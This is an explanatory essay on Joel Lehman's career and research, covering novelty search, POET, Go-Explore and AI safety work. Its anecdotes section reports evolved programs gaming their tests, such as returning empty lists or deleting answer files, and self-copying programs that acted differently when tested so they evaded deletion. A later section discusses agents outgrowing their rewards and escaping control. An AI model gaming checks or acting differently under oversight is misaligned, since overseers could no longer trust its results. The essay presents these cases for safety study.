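# Joel Lehman: career and main works, from novelty search to AI for human wellbeing

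## Doctoral work with Kenneth Stanley: novelty search and the book on objectives

Joel Lehman is a machine learning researcher best known for inventing the novelty search algorithm with Kenneth Stanley, his doctoral advisor at the University of Central Florida. He completed his doctorate in 2012, did a postdoc at the University of Texas at Austin, and then became a tenure-track professor at the IT University of Copenhagen. According to his biography from a residency at Stochastic Labs, he was the first employee of Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Uber acquired, and a founding member of Uber AI Labs, and later co-led the Open-Endedness team at OpenAI. In an interview published in January 2025, he described himself as an independent researcher.

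Stanley co-wrote the main papers of Lehman's doctoral years, and the experiments in several of them use an algorithm Stanley had developed earlier. Like Lehman, he later worked at Uber AI Labs and OpenAI. He then founded a social network, Maven.

### Evolutionary search and deception

An evolutionary algorithm imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. The score normally measures how close a candidate is to the goal. Machine learning researchers call it an objective function, and evolutionary computation researchers call it a fitness function. Neuroevolution applies this procedure to neural networks. Lehman and Stanley mostly used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley had published with Risto Miikkulainen in 2002. NEAT starts from very small networks and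 adds nodes and connections by mutation, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

An objective function can mislead a search when the way to the goal leads through candidates that score badly. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them. To open the trap, the wearer has to push them together, which looks like a step back. Pushing is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to the goal without resembling it. An objective function that penalises the stepping stones is deceptive in the technical sense that it leads the search into a dead end.

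They define deception loosely. A problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, following the objective function, will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Objective-based search therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition. The open questions are how common such problems are and whether search guided by something other than the objective does better on them.

Lehman and Stanley took their alternative from artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated worlds in the hope of reproducing the open-endedness of natural evolution, which keeps producing new and interesting things without a final goal. In worlds such as Tierra, where small programs compete for space on a virtual computer, the only criterion is survival and reproduction. These worlds produced interesting results for a while, and then innovation slowed. Researchers usually concluded that the worlds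 needed more detail. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley proposed rewarding novelty directly as a shortcut, treating an open-ended process as one that keeps producing novel forms. They acknowledged that most of the field defined open-endedness more strictly, as the prolonged production of *adaptive* traits.

### How novelty search works

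The experimenter first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze the list can be just the two coordinates of the place where it stops. Every candidate thus becomes a point in a behaviour space, and its novelty is the sparseness of the region around that point, which the algorithm computes as the average distance to the k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

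Here x is the new candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours in behaviour space, and dist is the experimenter's chosen measure of difference. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation, and any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold goes into the archive. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm is unchanged. The search uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

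Suppose that k = 3 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 0). The algorithm scores two new robots against those three points. A robot that stops at (3, 4) is 3, 4 and 5 units from them, so its novelty is 4. A robot that stops at (30, 40) is about 46.9, 48.3 and 50 units away, so its novelty is 48.4. If the goal is at (3, 10), behind a wall, a fitness function based on distance scores the robot at (3, 4) much higher, because it is 6 units from the goal and the other is about 40. Novelty search ranks the robot at (30, 40) higher, and with a novelty threshold of 10, only that robot enters the archive. Once three robots have stopped within 5 units of (30, 40), however, the next one to stop exactly there scores at most 5.

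Lehman and Stanley address the objection that novelty search would just list every possible behaviour. They argue that many different networks produce the same behaviour, so the space to cover is far smaller than the space of networks, and that walls and physics limit it further. In a post from his time in Austin, Lehman also compared the algorithm to skateboarding, where a professional is more likely than a beginner to invent a truly new trick because new tricks take skill. Similarly, a robot that has exhausted the ways of crashing into nearby walls has to steer to do anything new.

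### The maze and the walking robot

The main test in *Abandoning Objectives* used a simulated robot with six rangefinders, which measured the distance to obstacles, and four radar sensors, which showed the rough direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into turning and forward motion. Fitness was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal, and novelty depended on its final position. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT 40 times with each reward on each of two maps, under identical settings. As a control, they ran it with random selection.

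On the medium map, where dead ends lead close to the goal, both methods succeeded in every run. Novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness-based search 56,334, while random selection solved the map in only 21 runs. On the hard map, a robot must cross areas of much lower fitness before it can reach the goal. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on this map. Fitness-based search succeeded in 3, no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4.

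Both of these mazes were made by hand, and one was designed to be deceptive. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) generated 360 mazes at random, with shortest routes of very different lengths, and evolved small computer programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than fitness-based or random search did. But all three got worse as the routes grew longer, and none reliably solved mazes whose shortest route was more than 80 steps.

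They then tested novelty search on a harder task, walking. A simulated two-legged robot, which could sense only whether each foot touched the ground, had 15 seconds to get as far as it could. Random controllers fall over at once, and so do nearly all small variations on them. A fitness function that rewards distance therefore favours controllers that fall far, which does not lead towards walking. Novelty search described each controller's behaviour by the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, the controllers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those from fitness-based search travelled 2.88. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for fitness-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on controllers that took fewer than four steps.

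The comparison is not perfectly even, because novelty search received the whole sequence of positions and the fitness function received only the end result. Lehman and Stanley reply that a fitness function could not use the sequence without favouring a particular style of walking. That is fair, but part of novelty search's advantage may still come from the richer description. In both experiments, novelty search produced networks roughly a third the size of those from fitness-based search, a difference that became important for Stanley's later argument about objectives.

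### What the behaviour measure brings in

Choosing the behaviour measure takes knowledge of the task. Success in a maze depends on the robot's final position, so rewarding new final positions already gives the algorithm a lot of information. Lehman and Stanley concede that the measure must suit the domain and that it biases the search, but they point out that the fitness function in the maze uses the same information. They tested how much the choice matters by varying the measure on the hard map. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times along its path, giving a behaviour space of 400 dimensions, performance did not drop significantly. They also laid a grid over the maze and treated all positions within a square as identical. Even the worst grid, with only 16 squares, led to a solution after 117,107 evaluations on average. The search did badly when they used fitness itself, the robot's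 distance from the goal, as the behaviour measure. It succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs, because this measure treats positions on opposite sides of the maze as identical if they are equally far from the goal.

So the measure can be crude or bloated, as long as it separates the places the search needs to tell apart. Knowing which places those are still requires knowledge of the task, so the reply only weakens the objection. Researchers have since tried to automate the choice of measure. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, by Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, cites measures extracted automatically from a robot's sensor and motor readings, and UT Austin's page *Joel Lehman* lists a 2016 paper he wrote with Elliot Meyerson and Risto Miikkulainen on learning the measure.

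Another difficulty is that novelty search can wander endlessly through a large behaviour space. The 400-dimensional result suggests that the problem is irrelevant room in the space rather than the number of dimensions. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard map, robots could score as novel by driving out of the maze in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, down from a near-perfect record on the closed map. Fitness-based search solved it in 2.

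In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search as a remedy. A candidate's novelty counts only if the candidate passes a basic test, much as an organism must survive long enough to reproduce but is otherwise free to live in any way. In the open maze, the test might be that the robot stops inside the original boundary. This excludes useless areas from the search, but it requires the experimenter to know in advance what useful candidates must have in common, which strengthens the objection about task knowledge. If no early candidate passes the test, the search also has nothing to guide it.

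In 2015, Gomes and colleagues independently compared several variants of novelty search on six mazes, one of which opened onto a space that was 99.5% irrelevant to the task. One variant, which Gomes and Christensen had helped to invent, was a progressive form of minimal criteria, in which the bar rises and falls with the median fitness of the current generation. It offered little advantage over pure novelty search and did worse on the most deceptive mazes. This is unsurprising, because a bar set by fitness reintroduces the deception. The result is weaker evidence about the original, fixed criterion. The best performers mixed novelty and fitness, either in equal weights or as two separate goals, and found solutions significantly more often than pure novelty search did. Fitness apparently helps when it is not the only guide, so "Abandoning objectives" is not the best advice if taken literally.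 Lehman and Stanley had already suggested mixing the two, arguing that novelty search finds rough solutions but does not select for refining them.

Another objection, about terminology, is that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective normally specifies a region of the search space to aim for, whereas novelty depends on what the search has already visited and favours no particular region. The distinction holds, and the experimental results don't depend on whether novelty is called an objective.

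### Local competition and the dissertation

Lehman and Stanley's *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011) presented an influential way of mixing novelty with performance. Researchers who evolve virtual creatures, with bodies of jointed blocks and neural networks to move them, had long found that each run ends with a single body type, whichever is easiest to get moving. Searching only for novel body shapes would not help, since most odd bodies cannot move at all. Adding speed as a second goal helps, but it makes every creature compete with every other, and some body plans will never be fast. Lehman and Stanley give the example of ants and cheetahs, where competition on speed would eliminate the ants.

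Their solution gives each creature two scores, one for the novelty of its body, measured on dimensions such as height and mass, and one for how well it moves compared with the creatures whose bodies are most like its own. The algorithm keeps the scores separate and prefers one creature to another only if the first is at least as good on both and better on one, so both unusual creatures and locally excellent ones survive. A single run produced a wider range of working body types than a run with global competition did. Its fastest creatures were slower, however, because spreading a population of fixed size over many niches leaves fewer creatures in each. The method was an early example of what were later called quality diversity algorithms, which look for many different solutions, each good of its kind.

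Lehman's 2012 dissertation brought these algorithms together and added work on evolvability, the capacity of an organism or a program to evolve further. A search that always rewards difference should favour lineages whose offspring differ usefully from their parents. *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) found that selecting for novelty may often have this effect, as long as small mutations do not simply break the candidates. The dissertation also proposed that the creativity of natural evolution comes mostly from diversification, with competition secondary. Some biologists support this view, but it remains controversial, and experiments on simulated robots cannot settle it.

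### *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*

*Joel Lehman, OpenAI* (Qiu and Albrecht, 2021) notes in its introduction to an interview with Lehman that his dissertation work also led to a popular book. Stanley and Lehman published *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned: The Myth of the Objective* in 2015, applying their argument about search algorithms to human achievement. They argue that pursuing modest goals is fine because the steps are known. For ambitious goals, nobody knows the steps, and these seldom resemble the goal. The people who developed vacuum tubes, for example, were not trying to build computers. Measuring progress towards an ambitious goal is therefore misleading, and institutions that rely on such measurements will tend to filter out the steps that lead to it. Their examples include schools governed by standardised tests and funding agencies that want stated objectives and agreement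 among reviewers. They suggest that funders should sometimes back proposals on which reviewers sharply disagree.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* contains an early version of the reasoning. Lehman and Stanley observe that mathematics, art and technology have no single goal, and argue that this must be so. If the whole of society had one fixed goal, progress would stall if the goal were deceptive. If it were not deceptive, society would reach it and innovation would then end.

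Much of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group built for breeding pictures. A small network of mathematical functions generates each picture. Visitors pick the pictures they like from a set, the site produces mutated offspring, and after some rounds visitors can publish the result for others to continue. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted almost 10,000 images from over 1,000 users after seven years. They included recognisable butterflies, cars and skulls, most of whose recorded ancestors looked nothing like them.

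Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tested what happens when such a picture becomes the target. They took six published images and ran the site's own algorithm 20 times for each, with similarity to the image as the fitness function, a population ten times as large as the site's, and up to 30,000 generations. The algorithm reproduced the two simplest images in 14 and 11 runs, though with networks two to four times larger than necessary. It reproduced an image of an eye, which a user had found in 12 generations, only once, after 4,840 generations. It never reproduced a butterfly, an abstract pattern, or a skull that had taken users 74 generations.

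A serious criticism of the experiment is that its targets were chosen after the fact. A card player will probably never be dealt the same hand twice, but this does not show that wanting the hand prevents it from coming up. Similarly, Picbreeder users found the skull once, and nobody has shown that they would find it again. Woolley and Stanley anticipate this point and reply that the achievement is the steady supply of interesting images, of which the skull is only one. The images' ancestry also supports their case. The early forms of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a better measure of similarity would have given them even lower scores.

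The reply is good, but if the achievement is the whole collection, then Picbreeder is no evidence that someone who needs one specific thing, such as a vaccine, would do better without aiming at it. Its users also had aims. They chose according to their own tastes, some came with a particular picture in mind, and they judged what was worth keeping without a formula, but they had no common target. Lehman and Stanley describe science and technology in the same way, as driven by many individual goals that conflict with each other. For a funding agency, that amounts to advice to support people who want different things.

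## Austin, Copenhagen and Uber AI Labs

After his doctorate, Lehman went to the University of Texas at Austin to work with Risto Miikkulainen, Stanley's co-author on NEAT. According to UT Austin's page on Lehman, he also taught in the university's Freshman Research Initiative, where he ran a stream on computational intelligence in game design. He held a postdoc from BEACON, a centre for the study of evolution in action. In a post for the centre, he imagined shutting a bicycle in a huge closet for five billion years. The bicycle would predictably turn to rust, but if evolution had been running in the closet, it might be full of surprises. He was more interested in writing programs that could produce such surprises than in solving particular engineering problems.

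UT Austin and Stochastic Labs don't give dates for his posts, but his papers suggest approximate ones. The computer science bibliography dblp lists his first papers with Miikkulainen under 2013. By August 2015 he listed his affiliation as the Center for Computer Games Research at the IT University of Copenhagen, where he was an assistant professor. His exact arrival and departure dates are unknown.

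### Extinction events

*Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, August 2015) is about evolvability, a subject of Lehman's dissertation. It starts from the idea that a catastrophe that empties most ecological niches at random favours lineages that spread quickly into new ones, because a lineage that occupies many niches is more likely to have a survivor. In the paper's simplest model, an organism is a position on a grid of niches and a heritable probability that its offspring will move to a neighbouring niche. Without extinctions, the average probability stopped rising once the niches were full. When extinctions regularly wiped out all but five randomly chosen niches, it kept rising, and more frequent extinctions raised it further.

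That result is nearly built into the model, which defines evolvability as the tendency to move into new niches. A better test used simulated robots, one in a maze and one walking on two legs. A robot's niche was the grid square where it ended up. To estimate a controller's evolvability, Lehman and Miikkulainen mutated it 200 times and counted the squares the mutants reached. Across 60 runs per condition, every schedule of extinctions produced more evolvable populations than no extinctions did. Extinctions every 600 generations also produced significantly better robots on both tasks. Lehman and Miikkulainen concluded that extinctions may make evolution more inventive in the long term, and that engineers could add them to evolutionary algorithms. They concede that their extinctions are far harsher and more frequent than natural ones. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but cannot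 show how much extinctions contributed to the history of life.

### From Geometric Intelligence to Uber

Lehman's next employer, Geometric Intelligence, was a start-up led by Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University. Holden (2016) announced in *Founding Uber AI Labs* on 5 December that Uber had bought the company and that its 15 members would form the core of a new research division in San Francisco, directed by Marcus. Marinova (2016) wrote in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of* that the company was two years old and had reportedly never published research or offered a product. Lehman's biographies give no date for his hiring. He still listed Uber AI Labs as his affiliation in a 2020 journal article, and he was at OpenAI by February 2021.

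Jeff Clune, an expert on evolutionary algorithms who then taught at the University of Wyoming, took the same route. According to his CV, he was a senior leader at Geometric Intelligence from 2015 and a senior research manager at Uber AI Labs from 2017 to 2019. He had already written papers with Lehman, and he and Stanley were senior authors on the papers about the two algorithms described below. Clune later led a research team at OpenAI, became a professor at the University of British Columbia, and co-founded the company Recursive in January 2026.

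Much of the group's work applied evolutionary ideas to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn by trial and error from a reward.

### POET

Novelty search looks for new behaviour in a fixed world, which limits what it can find. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let the algorithm generate the world too. They wanted a process that keeps producing new problems while solving them, and they asked whether an algorithm could ever produce results worth waiting a billion years to see.

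They built on a 2017 method by Jonathan Brant and Stanley that evolves mazes together with robots that solve them. A maze survives if at least one robot can solve it, and a robot survives if it can solve at least one maze. The method doesn't select for robots that solve mazes well, and it discards any maze that is slightly too hard for the current robots, even if one of them could solve it with some practice. POET keeps such problems and trains agents on them.

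The test problem was a two-dimensional obstacle course for a simulated robot with two legs. A few numbers describe each course's stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. The robot's controller, or agent, is a small neural network with 24 inputs and 4 outputs, one for each hip and knee. It earns reward for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and effort, and loses 100 points if the robot falls. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved when the robot reached the end with at least 230 points.

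POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, and then repeats three operations.

- **Training.** Each agent practises on its own course. POET uses evolution strategies, a method that makes many noisy copies of the agent's weights, scores them all, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well.
- **New courses.** At intervals, POET mutates courses on which the agent already scores at least 200. It tries the existing agent on each mutated course and keeps only courses where the score falls between 50 and 300, so that they are neither hopeless nor trivial. Priority goes to the most novel courses. When the list is full, the oldest courses drop out.
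- **Transfer.** Also at intervals, POET tries the agents from all the other courses on each course. If one of them beats the current agent, a copy of it takes over.

The training step has a simple formula. If θ is the list of the agent's weights, the new weights are

θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × [E(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)εₙ]

Each ε is a list of random numbers, σ sets how much noise they add, E is the score on the course, and α sets the size of the step. Each step therefore moves the weights more in the direction of noise that led to high scores. The experiments used n = 512 copies per step and replaced raw scores with ranks.

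Transfer distinguishes POET from an ordinary curriculum, and one run shows how training on a harder course can improve an agent's walking on an easier one. On flat ground, an agent had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a course with small stumps and started a copy of this agent on it. The copy kept stumbling but eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. After further training it scored 349 there, while the crouching agent, given the same amount of computation, reached only 309.

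### How POET compared with direct training

Wang and colleagues first used POET's training method to train new agents directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. They made five attempts at each course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps.

| Course generated and solved by POET | Best score from direct training (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
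| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps mixed | 19.2 |

The directly trained agents typically walked up to an obstacle and stopped. Stopping avoids the penalty for falling, so small changes to the agent's behaviour only lower its score, a problem that work on novelty search calls deception.

A fairer comparison for POET is a curriculum that starts on flat ground and makes the obstacles harder step by step, towards those of the target course. Wang and colleagues sorted POET's courses into three levels of difficulty by how many of three thresholds they exceeded, one each for stump height, gap width and roughness. The curriculum often solved courses that exceeded one threshold but failed on those that exceeded two or three. POET solved courses at all three levels in each of three main runs, which took about ten days each on 256 processor cores.

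The targets in these comparisons were chosen after the fact, as in Woolley and Stanley's test with Picbreeder images. They include only courses that POET happened to solve, and nobody picked a hard course in advance to test whether POET could solve it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target. The computing budget also favours POET somewhat. The curriculum received as many training steps as POET had used on the line of ancestors leading to the solution, but that count excludes the steps used on the other courses running at the same time, which supplied the candidates for transfer.

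The test of transfer avoids both problems because it compares POET with a version of itself. In the main runs, about half of the attempts to replace an agent with one from another course succeeded. Wang and colleagues then ran POET three more times with transfer switched off, and it solved no course at the highest level of difficulty. Although three is a small number of runs, the result is good evidence that agents trained on other courses were needed to reach the hardest ones.

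The experiment gives less support to the word "endlessly" in the paper's subtitle. The obstacles had maximum sizes and the robot's body never changed, so POET would eventually have run out of harder courses. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), the same four researchers and three colleagues wrote that the original still did not balance creativity with optimisation well. The 2019 work won a best paper award at GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation.

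### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which Lehman co-authored, introduced a method for playing video games with rare rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of precise actions to earn the next points. Earlier methods rewarded agents for visiting unfamiliar places, but the agents often lost the way back to a promising place before they had finished exploring from it. Go-Explore stores each different situation it reaches as a stepping stone, along with the route to it. It returns to a stored situation without exploring on the way, explores from there, and stores whatever is new. A second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best routes reliably. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier method, and 666,474 when the researchers supplied knowledge such as the character's position and room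 number. The announcement started a debate over fairness, because the program could return to a situation by resetting the game's simulator, which a robot in the real world cannot do. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that this was acceptable in training as long as the final test used the unmodified game. A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2021.

### *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*

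POET and Go-Explore both deal with objectives that give a search too little guidance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes that Lehman organised with Clune and the biologist Dusan Misevic, deals mainly with searches that succeed but whose objective turns out to be wrong. It records stories that researchers had told at conferences but seldom published. The organisers sent a call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and made the contributors co-authors. The journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020.

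One story comes from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of blocks in 1994. He scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before he began measuring.

Peter Krcah later ran into the same problem twice. He wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. The creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high, but when he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked off and toppled head first, which swung its foot high into the air.

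Another case involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

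AI safety researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure of success in a way its designer did not intend. It differs from deception, as in the POET experiment, where the agents that stopped in front of obstacles scored poorly and a better search could have raised their scores. The program that returned an empty list already had a perfect score, so the designers had to change the test instead of improving the search. Sims's creatures are harder to classify, since a good runner might have beaten them, but falling was much easier to find. Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task.

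The story with the clearest parallel to concerns about AI comes from Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that were faster than their parents. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors. The programs had evaded the earlier tests without intending to, because those tests removed only programs that were fast while being tested.

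Some stories in the collection don't involve loopholes. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest one for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that walking with no foot touching the ground was impossible, until the search produced a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows. According to the collection, an accident led to the invention of novelty search. While breeding an alien face on Picbreeder, Stanley noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car.

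### What the anecdotes can support

Lehman and colleagues offered the stories to AI safety researchers as concrete examples of how hard it is to foresee what a given reward will encourage. They connected them to harmful side effects and to reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the intended task. They advised looking for loopholes as an adversary would and watching what a solution does instead of trusting its score, which is how Krcah discovered his toppling creatures. They also suggested that experiments with digital evolution could train people's intuitions about incentives, since experienced researchers get better at predicting the results, though they are still sometimes surprised.

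The collection is anecdotal evidence. The organisers asked for surprises and picked the best, and nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended, so the 32 cases cannot show how often specification gaming happens. The contributors gave first-hand accounts, which are more reliable than hearsay, but some were describing events from more than twenty years earlier. Surprise is also subjective, and Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers to measure how common it is.

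The collection could also have missed cases, because it included a story only if someone noticed that the result was wrong. Researchers might have overlooked a loophole that produced a plausible result. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than it appears from the stories.

The main lesson depends little on how often such surprises occur. A single empty list shows that a useless answer can get a perfect score on a test that looks sensible to a programmer, and the same thing happened to different people with different software. The abstract goes further and suggests that such surprises "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems", but a collection made up entirely of surprises cannot support that claim.

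Lehman continued with the subject on his own in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019), a chapter addressed to other researchers in his original field. According to its subtitle, it covers the research problems that impede the routine and safe use of evolution in the real world.

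## OpenAI: safe open-ended AI and evolution with language models

Lehman probably joined OpenAI between June 2020, when a paper listed Uber as his only affiliation, and February 2021, when Qiu and Albrecht introduced him as a research scientist there. He was still at the company in June 2022. The date he left is unknown.

Lehman co-wrote two papers on safety and ethics that appeared in June 2020, around the time of the move, but came from his work at Uber. Adrien Ecoffet, who had worked with him on Go-Explore, was first author of both. One paper gives Uber as Lehman's only affiliation. The 2021 conference version of the other lists both men at Uber and OpenAI, with a note that they did the work at Uber AI Labs.

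### Control over open-ended search

Specification gaming happens when a designer states a goal badly. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked what happens to safety when a search has no stated goal. They expected the question to become practical because machine learning researchers were starting to automate their own work, for instance by letting algorithms design neural networks. An algorithm that ran a whole research programme would have to explore broadly, since nobody can predict which ideas will succeed.

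They distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, experimenters can reward what they want fairly directly, such as accuracy in an image classifier. An experimenter who hopes that an open-ended search will produce intelligence has to reward something else, such as survival, and guess that intelligence will follow. If the search produces agents that can learn, they may pursue something different from both the reward and the experimenter's goal.

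They use biological evolution as an example, treating it as if its purpose had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction. Humans pursue proxies such as food and sex, which once served those ends but often no longer do. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and birth control separates sex from reproduction.

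Most AI safety researchers regard such a gap between reward and behaviour as a failure that should be prevented, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that humans have benefited from one. If people cared only about having as many descendants as possible, they would discard love, justice and creativity as inefficient. An open-ended search might therefore go best if its agents come to pursue goals beyond those it rewarded, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them under control.

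The example is less comforting than it sounds, because the people who approve of the outcome are the agents that broke free. Humans running a search would be in evolution's position, and an AI that outgrew its incentives could discard human interests too. Ecoffet and colleagues recognize this problem. They ask how likely evolved agents are to share human values or respect human beings, and note that the answer may depend on whether there are moral truths that any rational agent could discover.

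Much of the paper is a list of research questions. One is how predictable open-ended processes are. A researcher could run a search for a while, copy its state into several new runs with different random seeds, and measure how far the runs diverge. Another is whether people can steer these processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which is encouraging, but the cane toads people released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were released to fix.

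Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest benchmarks that researchers could build with existing algorithms. In one, novelty search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. In another, agents would train on POET's obstacle courses and then face them in a more realistic simulator, as a cheap substitute for tests with a physical robot. Interpretability, the study of how a trained network works internally, looks harder. The usual methods need manual analysis and suit particular kinds of network, whereas an open-ended search might produce a new kind. Neuroscientists have a similar task with the brain and have not yet reverse-engineered it.

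The paper contains no experiments and few firm recommendations, as its authors acknowledge. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) cites it for the tension between creativity and control, and adds that guidance that worked early in a search may stop working later, so designers would have to keep revising it.

### Voting between ethical theories

Even a designer who can control an agent has to decide how it should behave, and moral philosophers disagree about that. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) gave an agent several ethical theories. The designer assigns each theory a credence, the probability that it is right, perhaps after a survey.

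Adding up the theories' scores for each action, weighted by credence, works only if the theories use the same units, and nobody knows how to convert a utilitarian's units into those of someone who judges actions by rules. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 would not change which actions it recommends, but it would make that theory outweigh the others. Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its scale, so they use voting. They took the idea from moral philosophers, chiefly William MacAskill, and extended it from single choices to agents that take many small actions in sequence.

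One of the two ways of counting that they tested, variance voting, puts the theories on a common scale. For each theory, the agent subtracts the average score from the score of each action and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. With two theories, the total for action a is

total(a) = C₁ × (Q₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + C₂ × (Q₂(a) − μ₂)/σ₂

where C is a theory's credence, Q its score for the action including later consequences, μ its average score and σ its standard deviation. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

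Suppose a runaway trolley is about to hit six people. The agent can push a large man into its path, switch it to a track where it will hit two people, or do nothing. Under a utilitarian theory, everyone harmed counts, while under a deontological theory, only harm the agent causes counts, and pushing is much worse than switching. The table uses Ecoffet and Lehman's scores, treats the case as a single decision, and gives the utilitarian theory a credence of 60%.

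| | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −6 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote before weighting | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 |
| Deontological vote before weighting | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Weighted total | 0.01 | 0.43 | −0.44 |

Switching wins, although neither theory ranks it first. Ecoffet and Lehman also tested Nash voting, in which each theory has a voting budget and learns to allocate it strategically. In this kind of case, each theory put its whole budget on its top-ranked action, so the top choice of the theory with the higher credence beat the compromise.

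Ecoffet and Lehman show that variance voting also has a weakness, because an option that no theory would choose can change the result. In a simpler case, the agent can only divert the trolley from six people to one or do nothing. With 60% credence in utilitarianism, it diverts the trolley. The result changes when the agent can also press a button that causes a catastrophe, to which the utilitarian theory gives −300 and the deontological theory −10. Both theories reject the button, but it spreads out the utilitarian scores so much that dividing by their standard deviation almost erases the difference between one victim and six. The agent then does nothing unless its credence in utilitarianism is above about 86%.

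Deleting the button from the list of options would fix this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman found no obvious way to generalise the fix. The button did not affect Nash voting. Some flaw is unavoidable, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a voting system without an element of chance cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter decides everything.

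The tests took place in tiny grid worlds with scores set by hand. An agent in the real world would first have to recognise bodily harm or a broken law, which Ecoffet and Lehman describe as a substantial challenge in itself.

### The Open-Endedness team

At OpenAI, Lehman worked with Stanley again. The Stochastic Labs biography describes Lehman as a co-leader of the Open-Endedness team, while *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*, a staff profile from Stanley's current employer, Lila Sciences, names Stanley as its leader. Both can be true if Stanley headed the team but ran it jointly with Lehman.

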